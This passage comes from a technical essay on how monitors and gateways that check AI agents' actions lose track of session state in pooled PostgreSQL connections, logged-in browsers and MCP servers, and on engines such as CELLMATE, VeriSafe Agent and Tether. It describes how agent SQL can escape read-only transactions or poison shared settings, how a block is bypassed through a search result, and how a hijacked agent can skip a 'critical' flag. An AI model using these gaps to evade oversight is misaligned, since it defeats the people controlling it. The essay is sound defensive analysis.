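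According to Vivek, the July failures fell into three patterns. Some servers had a list of forbidden words that left out SET, which in some databases can change a user's password. Some let through a second statement, or a write in a statement beginning with WITH. Others pasted a tool's arguments straight into the SQL. A password change persists in the database, so the first pattern is an unrecognised write, even though SET is the keyword for session settings. The second could involve a lost transaction if the server used one, and the third is ordinary SQL injection. Hildebrand's numbers are therefore strong evidence against trusting the label "read-only", but they don't show how often lost session state causes the failures.

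### What one client leaves for the next

PostgreSQL starts a new process for each connection, so applications usually reuse connections from a pool. Each borrower also gets the session state that earlier borrowers left on the connection.

The reference server shared its connection pool between tool calls and closed a connection only after it had been idle for ten seconds. Datadog Security Labs showed how one call could therefore affect later ones. An agent submits SQL that ends the transaction and then sets the statement timeout to one millisecond. Any query on that connection that takes longer then fails, even if it comes from a different user, until the pool replaces the connection. If the transaction were still open, the server's rollback would restore the old timeout, so ending it removes both the read-only restriction and the rollback of session settings. Limiting the role's privileges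 doesn't help, since any role may change its own session's timeout.

This gives the code that handles the next call a wrong starting value. MCP has sessions between agent and server, but a new MCP session may reuse an existing database connection.

The leak does more harm when an access rule reads the setting. Suppose the sales platform uses transaction pooling, in which the pool lends a connection for one transaction at a time. A request for merchant 17 uses SET to change app.merchant to 17, then reads that merchant's orders. A request for merchant 42 then gets the same connection, but because of a bug, its code doesn't set app.merchant.

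| Step | With SET | With SET LOCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant 17's transaction sets the number | 17 | 17 |
| That transaction commits | 17 | no value |
| Merchant 42's transaction starts and sets nothing | 17 | no value |
| Merchant 42 reads the orders | sees merchant 17's orders | sees no orders, or gets an error |

SET LOCAL limits a setting to the current transaction. Vivek, whose company builds such systems, says that confusing SET with SET LOCAL is the most common tenant-scoping bug the company sees. A tenant is one of several customers who share a database. He advises taking the tenant from the authenticated login, never from an argument that the model fills in, and setting it with SET LOCAL in the same transaction as the query.

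That is right for queries written by a programmer but weaker for SQL written by a model. SET LOCAL keeps a value from reaching the next transaction, but the agent's SQL can still change the value within the current one if it can call set_config or include a second statement. An attacker who can steer the agent could then change the value directly, without waiting for one to leak from another transaction.

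### Resetting and pinning

Poolers, the programs that manage shared connections, handle leftover state in different ways. PgBouncer, a common one for PostgreSQL, can lend a client a connection for its whole session. When the client disconnects, PgBouncer by default runs a reset command that clears settings, temporary tables, prepared statements and locks, and returns the session to its original role. The next client starts from a known state, even though PgBouncer hasn't recorded what the previous client changed.

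In transaction pooling, PgBouncer doesn't run that reset by default. It treats session features such as SET, session-level locks and temporary tables that outlive a transaction as unsupported, and applications are supposed to avoid them. However, PgBouncer tracks a few settings for each client, such as time zone and character encoding, and restores them when it assigns the client a connection. It can do this because PostgreSQL notifies the client side whenever one of those settings changes, much as OpenBSD's kernel notified Systrace when a process's user ID changed.

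PgBouncer relies on programmers to read its list of unsupported features and avoid them. When an agent writes the SQL, compliance depends on the model's output, and PgBouncer doesn't stop a client from using an unsupported feature. An operator can make PgBouncer run its reset query after every transaction, which adds a command each time.

Amazon RDS Proxy, a pooler for databases hosted on AWS, also shares connections between transactions by default. But when it detects a session change that it can't track, it ties the client to its current connection until the client disconnects. AWS calls this pinning. On PostgreSQL, running a SET statement or creating a temporary table is enough to cause it. The client keeps the state it created, and no other client can use the connection. If many clients change settings, most connections are pinned and pooling saves few connections.

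Pinning is a sensible response to uncertainty because the proxy has to detect a change but doesn't have to interpret it. However, it can miss changes. On MySQL, calling a stored routine doesn't cause pinning, and RDS Proxy doesn't detect settings that the routine changes. The proxy may then lend the altered connection to another client.

The simplest remedy for a single server is to close the connection after every call, as the patched reference server does. This corresponds to running each shell command in a fresh process. Reconnecting takes some time, and the remedy works only if the server connects directly to the database. If the server connects through PgBouncer with transaction pooling, it closes only its connection to PgBouncer. PgBouncer keeps its own connection to PostgreSQL open, with its settings, and reuses it for the next client.

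### Privileges that outlast the transaction

PostgreSQL stores a role's privileges in the database, outside any session, and checks them for every statement. A role with read-only access to a table keeps that restriction after a transaction ends, on a connection borrowed from a pool, and when the gateway misclassifies a statement. If the agent uses such a role for the orders table, the gateway needs no information about the session to uphold the rule "this agent must not change orders".

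AWS recommends a dedicated database role as the strongest control for its PostgreSQL server. It advises operators to let the role only connect, use the schemas the agent needs and read their tables, and it advises against connecting as a superuser or as the cluster's master user. In its bulletin on the MySQL server, AWS calls the read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard" and says the database user's permissions are the effective boundary.

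AWS also suggests making transactions read-only by default for the role. This helps prevent accidental writes, but in PostgreSQL it only sets the session's starting value, which a statement in the session can change. A session can't remove limits on its privileges this way, because a role can't grant itself new ones. Some vendors offer a stricter read-only setting. Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents* describes a session mode for its hosted PostgreSQL that it calls immutable, and recommends using a read-only role as well. Tiger Data also suggests pointing agents at a read replica, a copy that is kept updated from the main database. An ordinary PostgreSQL replica rejects writes regardless of a session's settings.

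The server has to log in as the weaker role. If it connects as an administrator and then switches to that role, the current role is again session state, and a statement that resets it restores the administrator's privileges.

Vivek writes that a role with only read privileges can't execute a write, whatever SQL arrives. This is nearly true, but if the database has a function that changes data and runs with its owner's privileges instead of the caller's, a read-only role can change data by calling it. By default, every role may call a newly created function. A read-only transaction would still prevent the change while it stays open. An operator who sets up a role for an agent should check which functions that role can call.

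Privileges can't separate users who share one role. On the sales platform, a single role serves all merchants and must be able to read every merchant's orders, so its privileges let an agent working for merchant 42 read merchant 17's. Separating the merchants requires row-level security, which again relies on the session setting, with all its problems. Superusers and, by default, the table's owner bypass row-level security entirely. Willison (2025) discusses a case involving the database host Supabase in which the agent's role also bypassed it. He points out that Supabase's read-only mode would have prevented the agent from leaking data to an attacker by writing it into the database, but he still considers read-only access an enormous risk.

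An alternative that doesn't depend on session state is to give each user or tenant a separate login role and write the access rules in terms of that role. The agent then can't switch to another merchant by changing a setting, because it has no permission to take on another merchant's role. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes something close to this for its hosted databases, where the read-only tool runs each statement with the privileges of the database user who logged in through Google's identity system. The drawback is that different roles can't share pooled connections, so a platform with 5,000 merchants would need up to 5,000 small pools instead of one large one.

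## Browser sessions with a logged-in account

On the shared sales platform, one session setting determined which merchant's orders a query returned. Websites also keep session state for each logged-in visitor, but the browser supplies it automatically, and it never appears in an agent's tool call.

### How a website recognises a user

HTTP treats each request separately, so a website needs a way to connect a request with an earlier login. When a user logs in, the site usually creates a session record on its servers and sends the browser a long random identifier. The browser stores the identifier in a cookie and sends it with later requests to that site. The site looks up the identifier and treats the request as coming from the account in the matching record.

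A session cookie usually contains only an identifier, and the site keeps the session's state on its own servers. A browser can therefore still hold a cookie for a session that the site ended an hour ago. Some sites put the account's identity in the cookie itself, with a signature that exposes tampering, but they still decide on their own servers what the account may do.

A browser profile is the browser's stored data for one user or purpose. It includes cookies, which ordinary tabs in the profile share. If a user is logged in to a site in one tab and logs in to a second account there in a new tab, the new cookie typically replaces the old one, while the first tab still displays the first account's name. A click in the first tab then sends a request with the second account's cookie. Many sites put a token tied to the session in each form and reject a form whose token doesn't match, but gateway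 designers can't assume that every site does.

### One click, four outcomes

Agents can control a browser through the MCP server for Playwright, Microsoft's browser-automation software. According to Playwright's *Snapshots*, the server describes a page as a text outline, called a snapshot, in which each element has a short reference. To click an element, the agent sends its reference, such as e12 for a "Submit" button in one of Playwright's examples.

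Suppose a user has two accounts at an online shop for office supplies, a personal one and one that charges her employer. She has told the gateway that the agent may spend up to 50 of her own money but must ask before spending her employer's. On two of the shop's pages, the element e12 happens to be a "Submit" button.

| Page in the current tab | Account at the shop | Call the gateway receives | What the shop does |
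|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | personal | click e12 | saves the address |
| Checkout, total 38 | personal | click e12 | charges her own card |
| Checkout, total 38 | employer's | click e12 | charges the employer |
| Checkout, total 38 | none, because the login has expired | click e12 | shows a login page |

The call alone doesn't distinguish these rows. A gateway that keeps the latest snapshot can tell the first row from the others, because the snapshot includes the page's text. It can tell the second row from the third only if the page displays the account, and the account displayed is the one that was logged in when the page loaded. If the login has since expired, the second and fourth rows look identical on screen.

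### What a gateway can read

Three holders share the authoritative state.

| Holder | State | What a gateway can read | What it has to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | open tabs, current tab, page address and contents, history | all of it, if it has access to the browser | whether the page will still be the same when the click runs |
| Profile | cookies and other data that sites have stored | the stored values and expiry dates | which account a random identifier stands for |
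| Site | account, role, basket, time of the last password check, whether the session is still valid | only what the site puts in a page or response | everything else |

A gateway in front of Playwright could request a snapshot before every click, much as Janus queried the kernel before a bind. Playwright's *Profile & State* also describes a tool that saves the login state to a file. Neither the snapshot nor the saved file gives the gateway the shop's own record of the session.

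The monitor could find out which account is logged in by opening the shop's account page and reading the name there. This takes an extra request for every decision, and at sites that extend a login whenever the user is active, the request also changes the session. The time of the last password check is harder to find out. Some sites ask for the password again before a dangerous operation, then don't ask again for a few minutes, so a click on "Delete" can either bring up a password form or delete something at once, depending on when the user last entered the password.

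Inferring the page from past tool calls is worse. In preliminary experiments with Browser Use, a framework for browser agents, Meng, Feng and colleagues (*CELLMATE*, 2025) considered blocking the agent from navigating directly to the news site Hacker News. The agent could easily get around the block by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. A gateway that updated its record only on "navigate" calls would miss that transition and still list DuckDuckGo as the current site.

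### Changes that no tool call makes

In a browser, many changes come from parties other than the agent:

- A site can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the browser to a different address from the one in the call.
- Scripts on the page can change a total, open a dialog or replace a button while the agent is choosing its next action.
- The site can end a session after a fixed time or because an administrator has changed the user's role.
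- The user can switch accounts in another tab, or add something to the basket from a phone.
- Several agents can share one browser. Playwright's *Configuration* lists an option that gives all connected clients the same cookies and tabs.
- The browser can close. Playwright closes an idle browser that runs without a visible window after an hour without tool calls. The next call starts a new browser, and in the mode that keeps cookies only in memory the login is gone.

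A fresh snapshot will show the first two but may not show the rest, because a page that loaded before the change can stay the same. Requesting a snapshot is therefore a weaker remedy than querying the kernel was for Janus, where the kernel held everything the rule needed.

Playwright reduces the risk of clicking the wrong element by making element references, such as e12, expire when the page changes. A click on an expired reference fails with a request to take a new snapshot. But the agent can also identify a button by its role and name, and that description can match a "Submit" button on whatever page is open. Switching accounts in another tab may not change the page, so e12 can remain valid even though the browser is now logged in to a different account.

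Chrome Relay, a small tool through which agents control Chrome, did not at first expire element references when a new page loaded. Chrome reuses its internal element numbers on each new page, so a click using an old reference landed on an unrelated link, and the tool reported success. The problem is similar to the one in Janus, where descriptor 7 came to refer to something else. Chrome Relay now discards all references when the browser loads a new page.

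If a script redraws only part of a page, Chrome Relay looks for a replacement element with the same role, name and position. This keeps the agent working, but in a reordered list, the "Delete" button in the same position could belong to a different item.

That wrong click is the closest this literature comes to an incident, but it happened because a tool acted on an old reference, and no monitor approved a forbidden action. Meng and colleagues mention attacks that exploit the gap between check and use in browsers, but neither they nor the documentation of Playwright, OpenAI and Anthropic describes a gateway allowing something harmful because its copy of the browser's state was out of date. The argument that gateways can lose track of browser state rests on how cookies and pages work, which is weaker evidence than the published flaws in Janus, Cursor and the PostgreSQL servers.

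### Which profile the agent gets

A monitor needs the correct starting state, which for a browser session depends on the profile. Playwright's MCP server by default keeps a profile on disk for each project folder, so logins carry over between sessions. Playwright's command-line tool by default discards the profile when the browser closes. Someone who switches between the two could easily assume the wrong starting state.

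The MCP server also has an isolated mode, in which each session starts with no cookies, much as each shell command can run in a fresh process. An operator can load a saved login into the session and so know which account it started with, though the shop may have ended that login since.

OpenAI offers both arrangements. Its *Codex Chrome extension* lets the agent work in the user's own Chrome profile, for tasks that need an existing login at sites such as Gmail or Salesforce. According to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the browser inside that app has its own state, although the user can log in there too.

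OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas had an explicit logged-out mode, in which the agent used no existing cookies (*Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*). In its launch text, quoted by Willison, OpenAI said its precautions, including this mode, didn't eliminate every risk. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, with 9 August 2026 as the announced last day. OpenAI's guides to the Chrome extension and the built-in browser don't mention a logged-out mode, but a user can get much the same effect by clearing the built-in browser's cookies and not logging in.

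Logging out removes the problem of which account is active, but also most of the reasons for giving an agent a browser login. For work that needs an account, a separate profile with only one login is a good compromise, and better still if the site offers an account with limited rights. If the shop enforces a spending limit of 50 on the agent's own account, the gateway doesn't have to track the total, just as it doesn't have to track transactions when the agent has a read-only database role.

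### Lists of permitted sites

All three makers let users or administrators restrict which sites an agent may open. These site lists help keep an agent off sites it has no reason to visit, but they don't track which account is active, and one entry covers every row of the shop table.

Playwright describes its lists of allowed and blocked origins (an origin is a protocol, host name and port) as convenience defences and "not a security boundary", because they do not affect redirects and someone can deliberately work around them. A gateway that compares the address in a "navigate" call with such a list checks only the initial address, and a redirect may then take the browser elsewhere. Playwright advises operators to rely on permissions in the client application for real isolation.

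By default, OpenAI's Chrome extension asks before the agent interacts with each new host, and the user can allow the host for one chat, allow it permanently, or block it. Removing a host from the blocklist only lets Codex ask about it again. A host name doesn't identify the logged-in account, so the user has to check which account is active. OpenAI doesn't spell out what the lists fail to guarantee, but its guide to the built-in browser tells users to review the active account before letting ChatGPT continue, and to stop the task if it opens the wrong account or page.

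Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has a permission called "Always allow actions on this site". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* warns that "Claude may take unintended actions across the website" under this permission. Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization. Administrators of team accounts can add their own lists of allowed and blocked sites. Anthropic also blocks some categories of sites, but *Using Claude in Chrome safely* says it has probably not identified every site in them.

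The guide also lists actions that Claude may not take under any permission, including purchases and permanent deletions. This rule depends on what an action does, so it is more precise than a site list, but something has to recognise that e12 on the checkout page makes a purchase. In the automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action and can see the latest screenshot. The screenshot should be enough to tell the checkout page from the address page, but not to identify the account if the page doesn't display it.

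Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, another version of the safety page, reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in internal tests with Claude Opus 4.8, and adds that the chance of an attack is still not zero. The figure doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes, such as placing an order from the wrong account.

### Checking the request instead of the click

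A click that affects a site normally does so through an HTTP request, which is easier to interpret than the click. Meng and colleagues built CELLMATE, a Chrome extension that checks requests regardless of how the agent produced them.

The design relies on the site's developers to publish an "agent sitemap", a list that pairs each security-relevant request with a name. On Amazon, for example, a request that submits data to the place-order address is called PlaceOrder. Developers or other trusted parties write policies that allow a named action, refuse it, or allow it conditionally. A language model selects the policies a task needs, working only from the user's instruction and the policy descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and the extension then checks every request against it.

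In the shop example, saving an address and placing an order are now different requests, regardless of the button's number. The second and third rows still look the same because a sitemap entry identifies a request by its method, URL and body, and the two orders may differ only in their cookie. A developer could make the extension also read the account name from the page, but that name may be out of date.

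CELLMATE already has this problem with prices. A rule such as "check out only if the total is at most 50 dollars" needs the total, but on Amazon the total appears on the page and not in the order request. The browser discards the checkout page before it sends the order, so the extension saves the total while the page is open. This saved total is shadow state, and Meng and colleagues recognise that it can be stale. Suppose the basket contains one item at 40 dollars, and the agent raises the quantity to two and checks out before the page updates. The extension compares the saved total of 40 dollars with the limit and allows an order for 80 dollars.

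Meng and colleagues propose that each action start only after the effects of the previous one have finished. In general the site has to cooperate, as Amazon does by disabling its checkout button until the new total appears. For other sites, they put a small proxy between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes. This delay helps if the update arrives in time, but not if the user has added an item from a phone and the open page never updates.

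The extension can also count requests. Without a count, an agent under the 50-dollar rule could check out two baskets of 49 dollars each. The monitor keeps this count itself, as it does with a quota on attempts.

Meng and colleagues tested whether three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) could choose the right policies for 209 tasks in retail, travel and version control. Each model chose the right set in at least 94% of tasks in every category. The models did less well when they also had to fill in values such as a spending limit, getting everything right in 81% to 97% of the 32 retail tasks of that kind.

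The enforcement test used two harmless tasks on GitLab, a site for hosting code, from a benchmark called WASP. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against any model Meng and colleagues tried. They therefore assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and wrote scripts that directly carried out all 12 of the benchmark's GitLab attacks, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. CELLMATE blocked all 12. With CELLMATE, loading a series of pages took 7% to 15% longer, depending on the length of the sitemap.

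This is good evidence that the extension stops actions the policy forbids outright. None of the 12 attacks depended on a stale value, so the result doesn't show how often the copied totals are wrong.

CELLMATE depends on a complete and current sitemap. If an entry is missing or wrong, the user has only the protection they had without CELLMATE. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 operations, and somebody has to update such a list whenever the site changes. CELLMATE also doesn't cover traffic over WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates. Nor can it prevent misuse of a permitted action, so an agent allowed to comment on GitLab issues can post a harmful comment.

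### Checking the expected change

A monitor could also work inside the application, where the code behind a button has access to what it is about to do. Lee, Im and colleagues (2025) take this approach with VeriSafe Agent in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*. They built it for Android apps, but the idea would carry over to web pages.

The app's developers declare the facts that matter, such as a restaurant's name or a reservation's time, and add code to the relevant buttons that computes how a tap would change them. A language model translates the user's instruction into rules about those facts, once per task. For "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", the main rule is:

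*name = R, date = today, time < 19:00, available = true → Reserve*

When the agent taps a button, the added code first works out the expected change, and VeriSafe Agent checks it against the rules. The button's original code runs only if the check passes. A fact the app hasn't shown yet has no value, and any condition on it counts as false, so a reservation stays blocked while its time is unknown. This is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder describe.

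Many taps are intermediate steps. An agent told to buy three apples may add them one at a time, so the quantity is wrong after the first tap. VeriSafe Agent therefore only warns about an ordinary mismatch and lets the action through if the agent repeats it. It blocks an action outright only when the action is critical, meaning that it directly achieves a goal such as making a reservation.

The agent itself marks its actions as critical. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, which are Lee and colleagues' main concern. But it is a serious weakness against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent could leave the mark off and repeat the action after the warning. Codex had a similar problem when it used a sandbox boundary supplied by the model.

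Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions across 18 apps. Half matched a recorded series of steps, and half had a detail changed so that the recorded steps were wrong. The version that could draw on facts saved from earlier successful tasks judged 98.33% correctly, which works out to four false alarms and one missed error. The version without saved facts judged 94.3% correctly. An agent that completed 10 of 25 harder tasks alone completed 19 or 23 with VeriSafe Agent's feedback, depending on the version. Having a second language model review the agent's actions did not help it complete any of the tasks it had failed.

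Lee and colleagues had no access to the commercial apps' code, so they annotated the screens by hand with the facts and expected changes. The experiment shows that the checking works well when the descriptions are right, but it doesn't test whether developers would write correct descriptions or whether an app's predictions match what its server does.

Zhou and Zhang say that checks of this kind depend on accurate application models, among other things. A website's model has to cover more than the page, because a table that was free when the page loaded may be gone when the server receives the reservation. When an outcome depends on a network response, developers can report the new value only after the action, which is too late to block it. VeriSafe Agent also treats two texts as equal if a model rates their meanings as similar enough. This works for "Jan 01" and "January 1st" but could match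 two different accounts with similar names.

If the user switches accounts in another tab, a web version would have the same gap as CELLMATE, because the page's code would still check against the account that was logged in when the page loaded. The shop could close the gap by having the page send the displayed account and total with the order, and refusing the order if either differs from the shop's own records. The gateway would then need to check only the values in the request.

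## Tool servers that remember earlier calls: sessions in the Model Context Protocol

An MCP tool call is easier to check than a click or a shell command because it consists of a tool's name and a set of labelled arguments, in the same format for every MCP server behind a gateway. But the call doesn't show what each server remembers from earlier calls. A server may have a project selected, a file open or an account signed in, and the next call can depend on any of these without mentioning them.

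### Two calls or one

Suppose an agent is allowed to delete files in a project called sandbox but not in one called payroll. The server's select_project tool sets the current project, and its delete_file tool takes only a file name. The gateway has to keep track of the last project selected to decide whether to allow a deletion.

The user has two conversations open, A and B, and the application connects both to the same running server. The server stores one project at a time, but the gateway keeps a separate record for each conversation.

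| Step | Call | Project selected on the server | Gateway's record for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: select_project "sandbox" | sandbox | sandbox |
| **2** | **B: select_project "payroll"** | **payroll** | **sandbox: wrong from here on** |
| 3 | A: delete_file "notes.txt" | payroll | sandbox, so the gateway allows the call |

The gateway received the call in step 2, and its rule allows the selection because the rule restricts only deletions. The gateway recorded the change only for B, so it missed the transition for A.

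If delete_file also takes the project as an argument, the gateway can read "sandbox" or "payroll" in the call it is judging, and B's selection makes no difference. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, gives a similar example, in which select_environment precedes a call that reads logs. It classifies a value set by such a call as a parameter, which belongs in the request. A shopping basket is harder to move into the request because its contents build up over many calls.

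### How sessions worked

MCP names its revisions by date. Remote servers could keep sessions in the revisions from 2025-03-26 to 2025-11-25. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. The client opens with an "initialize" request, in which the two sides agree on a protocol version and exchange their capabilities.
2. The server may assign a session identifier and return it in an HTTP header.
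3. The client must then send that identifier with every later request.
4. The server may end the session at any time. It must then answer the old identifier with a "404 Not Found" error, and the client must start a new session.

The identifier works much like a website's session cookie. A gateway can use it to group calls, but not to find out what the server has stored for them. The 404 error at least signals that the gateway should discard its record, but the protocol had no equivalent for a change of selected project.

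Local servers never had session identifiers. The client starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly, so any state the server keeps can last as long as the process.

A session also had no fixed relation to a conversation. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, reports that ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, and that Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop applications and code editors kept one session open from launch until they closed, so two conversations could share a selected project. Web clients typically started a session on each page load. Almost no client resumed an old session after a restart.

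If every call gets a new session, the server loses the selected project before the deletion arrives. The deletion then fails harmlessly, unless the server falls back on a default project that the gateway has no record of.

A server's tool list could depend on the session's state. A database server might list only connect_database at first, then add query and list_tables once the agent had connected. A gateway's saved copy of the list was therefore also shadow state. Alexander cites the agentgateway project, whose developers kept a separate copy for each session because the specification didn't guarantee that a list from one session was valid in another.

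### Why the maintainers removed them

On 19 December 2025, two maintainers published *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (Van Gent and Smith, 2025), a plan to make the protocol stateless, so that each request would carry everything needed to process it. Their reasons were mainly operational. Busy services run many copies of a server behind a load balancer, which distributes requests among them. Sessions forced the balancer to send each client back to the same copy, which made scaling harder. It was also unclear where a session began and ended.

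At that point they meant to keep sessions but make them explicit, possibly with something like cookies. The Model Context Protocol roadmap for 2026 still listed "explicit mechanisms to handle sessions" as an aim. The maintainers instead adopted Alexander's proposal, created on 11 March 2026, which removed sessions altogether. They froze the release candidate on 21 May and published the final revision, named 2026-07-28, on that date. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post confirms that the revision removed both the opening handshake and the session identifier. A Model Context Protocol post from November 2026 gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next revision.

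Alexander gives two reasons besides the unpredictable lifetime of sessions. First, clients couldn't safely reuse a tool list, so an agent that started 30 helpers, each connected to 10 servers, had to fetch 300 lists when 10 would have been enough. Second, a session gives the agent exactly one of everything. Helpers researching products for one order should share a basket but use separate browsers, and neither a shared session nor separate sessions allow both.

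Preventing stale records in monitors isn't one of the main reasons for the change. It helps with that only where it leads developers to include the state in their calls.

### The tool can still remember

A tool can still remember earlier calls after the session is removed from the protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026) makes this point in its post on the release candidate, under the heading "Stateless protocol, stateful applications". A local server that keeps the selected project in process memory works as before. Alexander advises developers to stop relying on process memory, but the protocol can't detect whether they have.

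His proposal includes a survey in which a language model classified 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90.0% of them, the application's own code never referred to the session identifier, and only 2.5% stored application state under it. These figures are good evidence that the change breaks few servers. They are weaker evidence of how many servers remember earlier calls, because the survey looked for a session identifier and local servers never had one. Alexander calls local servers that rely on process memory the most common kind of stateful server.

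For the 2.5%, the survey suggests moving the state to explicit identifiers or tying it to the authenticated user. Tying it to the user could make matters worse for a gateway. If the server stores the selected project under the user's account, the project is still missing from the call, and all the user's conversations on every device now share it.

A gateway will also have to handle both the old and new revisions of the protocol for some time, because servers that depend on sessions can stay on the old one, and a client that supports both uses whichever the server supports. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support across its products as still rolling out.

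### Where gateways keep session data

Under the old revisions, an operator running several copies of a remote server typically needed either routing that kept each client on one copy or a shared store of session data. Google explains that the session identifier tied a client to the container that held its session in memory, and lists a "Session Not Found" error among the scaling problems. Alexander notes that the official TypeScript SDK had no public function for rebuilding a session on another machine.

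A gateway's own records have the same problem. If one copy of the gateway records that conversation A selected sandbox, and the deletion goes to a different copy, that copy has no record to check. This seldom showed up when calls were routed by session identifier, because the same copy usually received both. Under the new revision any copy can receive any call, so a gateway that tracks a server's state needs storage that all its copies share.

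The gateway also needs a new way to tell which calls belong together. Alexander suggests replacing the session identifier with the authenticated user or an identifier for related requests. Grouping by user merges all of a user's conversations into one record. That would be an improvement in the earlier example, where the server also had a single project for both conversations, but it would be wrong for a server that runs one process per conversation. The gateway's record has to cover the same calls as the server's memory, and the protocol gives the gateway no way to find out which calls those are.

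Some gateways make local servers available over the network by starting a separate server process for each session. The gateway assigns calls to processes, so it can at least track which calls share a server's memory. According to Alexander, these gateways need a replacement for the session identifier, such as the user, a cookie or a header that the gateway issues. A cookie or gateway-issued header can keep conversations separate. If the gateway groups calls by user, two conversations that previously had separate processes will share one process and its selected project.

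Vendors of larger platforms have mostly welcomed the change because it makes servers easier to run. In the release post, AWS's Swami Sivasubramanian says that developers using its AgentCore service can deploy servers without managing sessions. Microsoft's Tina Schuchman describes a single endpoint in Foundry that combines tools and centralises governance and identity. Neither says whether a policy rule can refer to an earlier call.

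### Rules that read one request

The new revision does make rules about the current call easier to write. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires clients to repeat the tool's name in an HTTP header, and a server can mark simple arguments for the client to copy into headers too. If the server marks the project argument, a gateway can allow delete_file only when the project header contains "sandbox", without reading the request body.

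The header is only a copy, however, and the server may act on the value in the body. The specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to reject a request if the two values differ. Older revisions don't require this, so a gateway that enforces policy on these headers should check the protocol version and refuse older requests. Even then, the gateway relies on the server to compare the values. If the server can't be trusted to do so, the gateway should read the body itself.

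The gateway should refuse any call without a project header. The client sends no such header when the agent leaves out the project, and the server may then fill in a project saved from an earlier call. The client also has to encode names that contain characters unsuitable for a header, so the gateway has to decode them before checking them against the rule. Otherwise a list of forbidden projects could miss an encoded name.

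Headers describe only the request they come with, so a rule about earlier calls still needs the gateway's own record.

### Passing an identifier, and knowing what it means

For state that doesn't fit into an ordinary argument, the maintainers recommend a handle, an identifier that the server creates and the model passes back in later calls. For example, create_basket returns a basket number, which add_item and checkout take as an argument. An agent can have two baskets or share one with a helper, and each call shows which basket it affects.

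Alexander advises developers to make handles opaque, because a model may try to guess one that encodes a user's name and a date. This is sensible for the server, but it makes later requests harder for the gateway to interpret. If open_project "sandbox" returns the handle p_7f3, the gateway can't tell from a later request to delete a file in p_7f3 which project that is. It has to store the result of open_project or query the server.

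A gateway can safely remember what a handle refers to if that never changes while the handle exists. Alexander recommends setting the target when creating the handle, as in create_context(cluster="staging"), instead of creating a blank context and then calling set_cluster. He wants to save a call and avoid half-configured state, but the advice also helps a monitor. If set_cluster can redirect an existing handle, a gateway that overlooks that call will be wrong about the handle's target, as Janus was about descriptor 7 after dup2 changed what it referred to.

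A gateway may also receive a handle whose creation it never observed, because handles remain in chat transcripts and users can paste them into a new conversation or give them to another agent. If the server does not answer a query about the handle, the gateway should refuse the call. The gateway also cannot rely on the end of a connection to determine when to delete a handle's entry. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a handle needs an owner, a lifetime and a means of cleanup, which the protocol no longer manages.

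Where users log in, the server should check the handle together with the caller's credentials on every call. Alexander says the official Python kit routed requests by session identifier without checking that the caller had created the session, so another logged-in user with a leaked identifier could take over the session. Checking both prevents this, but it shows only that the user may open payroll. If the agent acts with the user's full rights, the server will also accept its payroll handle, and the rule against deleting files there still depends on the gateway knowing what the handle refers to. The server could enforce the rule itself if the agent's credentials covered only sandbox.

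Adding a readable project name next to the handle doesn't necessarily help. If the server acts on the handle and ignores the name, a model can send "sandbox" with the handle for payroll and pass a check on the name. Codex had a related flaw, in that it accepted a sandbox boundary from the model. A gateway can rely on the name only if the server rejects calls in which the name and handle don't match.

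State that passes through the client also needs protection. In the new revision, a server that needs a user's confirmation returns a question and a block of state, and the client repeats the call with the answer and the same block. In the example from the post on the release candidate, the question is "Delete 3 files?" and the block decodes to a step number and three file names, with no signature. This is only an illustration, and the danger from prompt injection is limited because the client handles the block instead of the model. But if a server took the file names from such a block, a compromised client could replace them after the user had agreed. The server can prevent this by signing the block and checking the signature when the block comes back.

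## Tether and other policy engines that record an agent's history

Naming the project in every request helps a gateway work out what a call will do, but some rules also depend on what the agent did earlier, which no request contains. For example, an agent may be allowed to upload status reports to an outside site but not to send the company's inventory there. The file system doesn't store where a report's contents came from, so the monitor has to record whether the agent copied the inventory into the report.

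Tether, built by Sistla and colleagues, is a policy engine that records the history of agents working in a Linux terminal. It attaches a sensitivity label to every file and updates the labels as data moves. To see where data moves, it runs each command in isolation before letting the results take effect.

### Three commands and one label

In Sistla and colleagues' example, data/servers.csv contains the inventory and is initially labeled Sensitive. Every other file is initially labeled Public, and a simplified rule lets only Public files leave the machine.

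| Step | Command | Decision | Label of scratch/report.txt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com | allow | Public |
| 2 | copy data/servers.csv over scratch/report.txt | allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | upload scratch/report.txt to api.github.com | refuse | Sensitive |

Step 2 breaks no rule because nothing leaves the machine, but it changes the report's label. If the agent first copies the data to a temporary file, the label moves with each copy and Tether still refuses the upload. A report copied from a public template stays Public, so Tether allows the upload.

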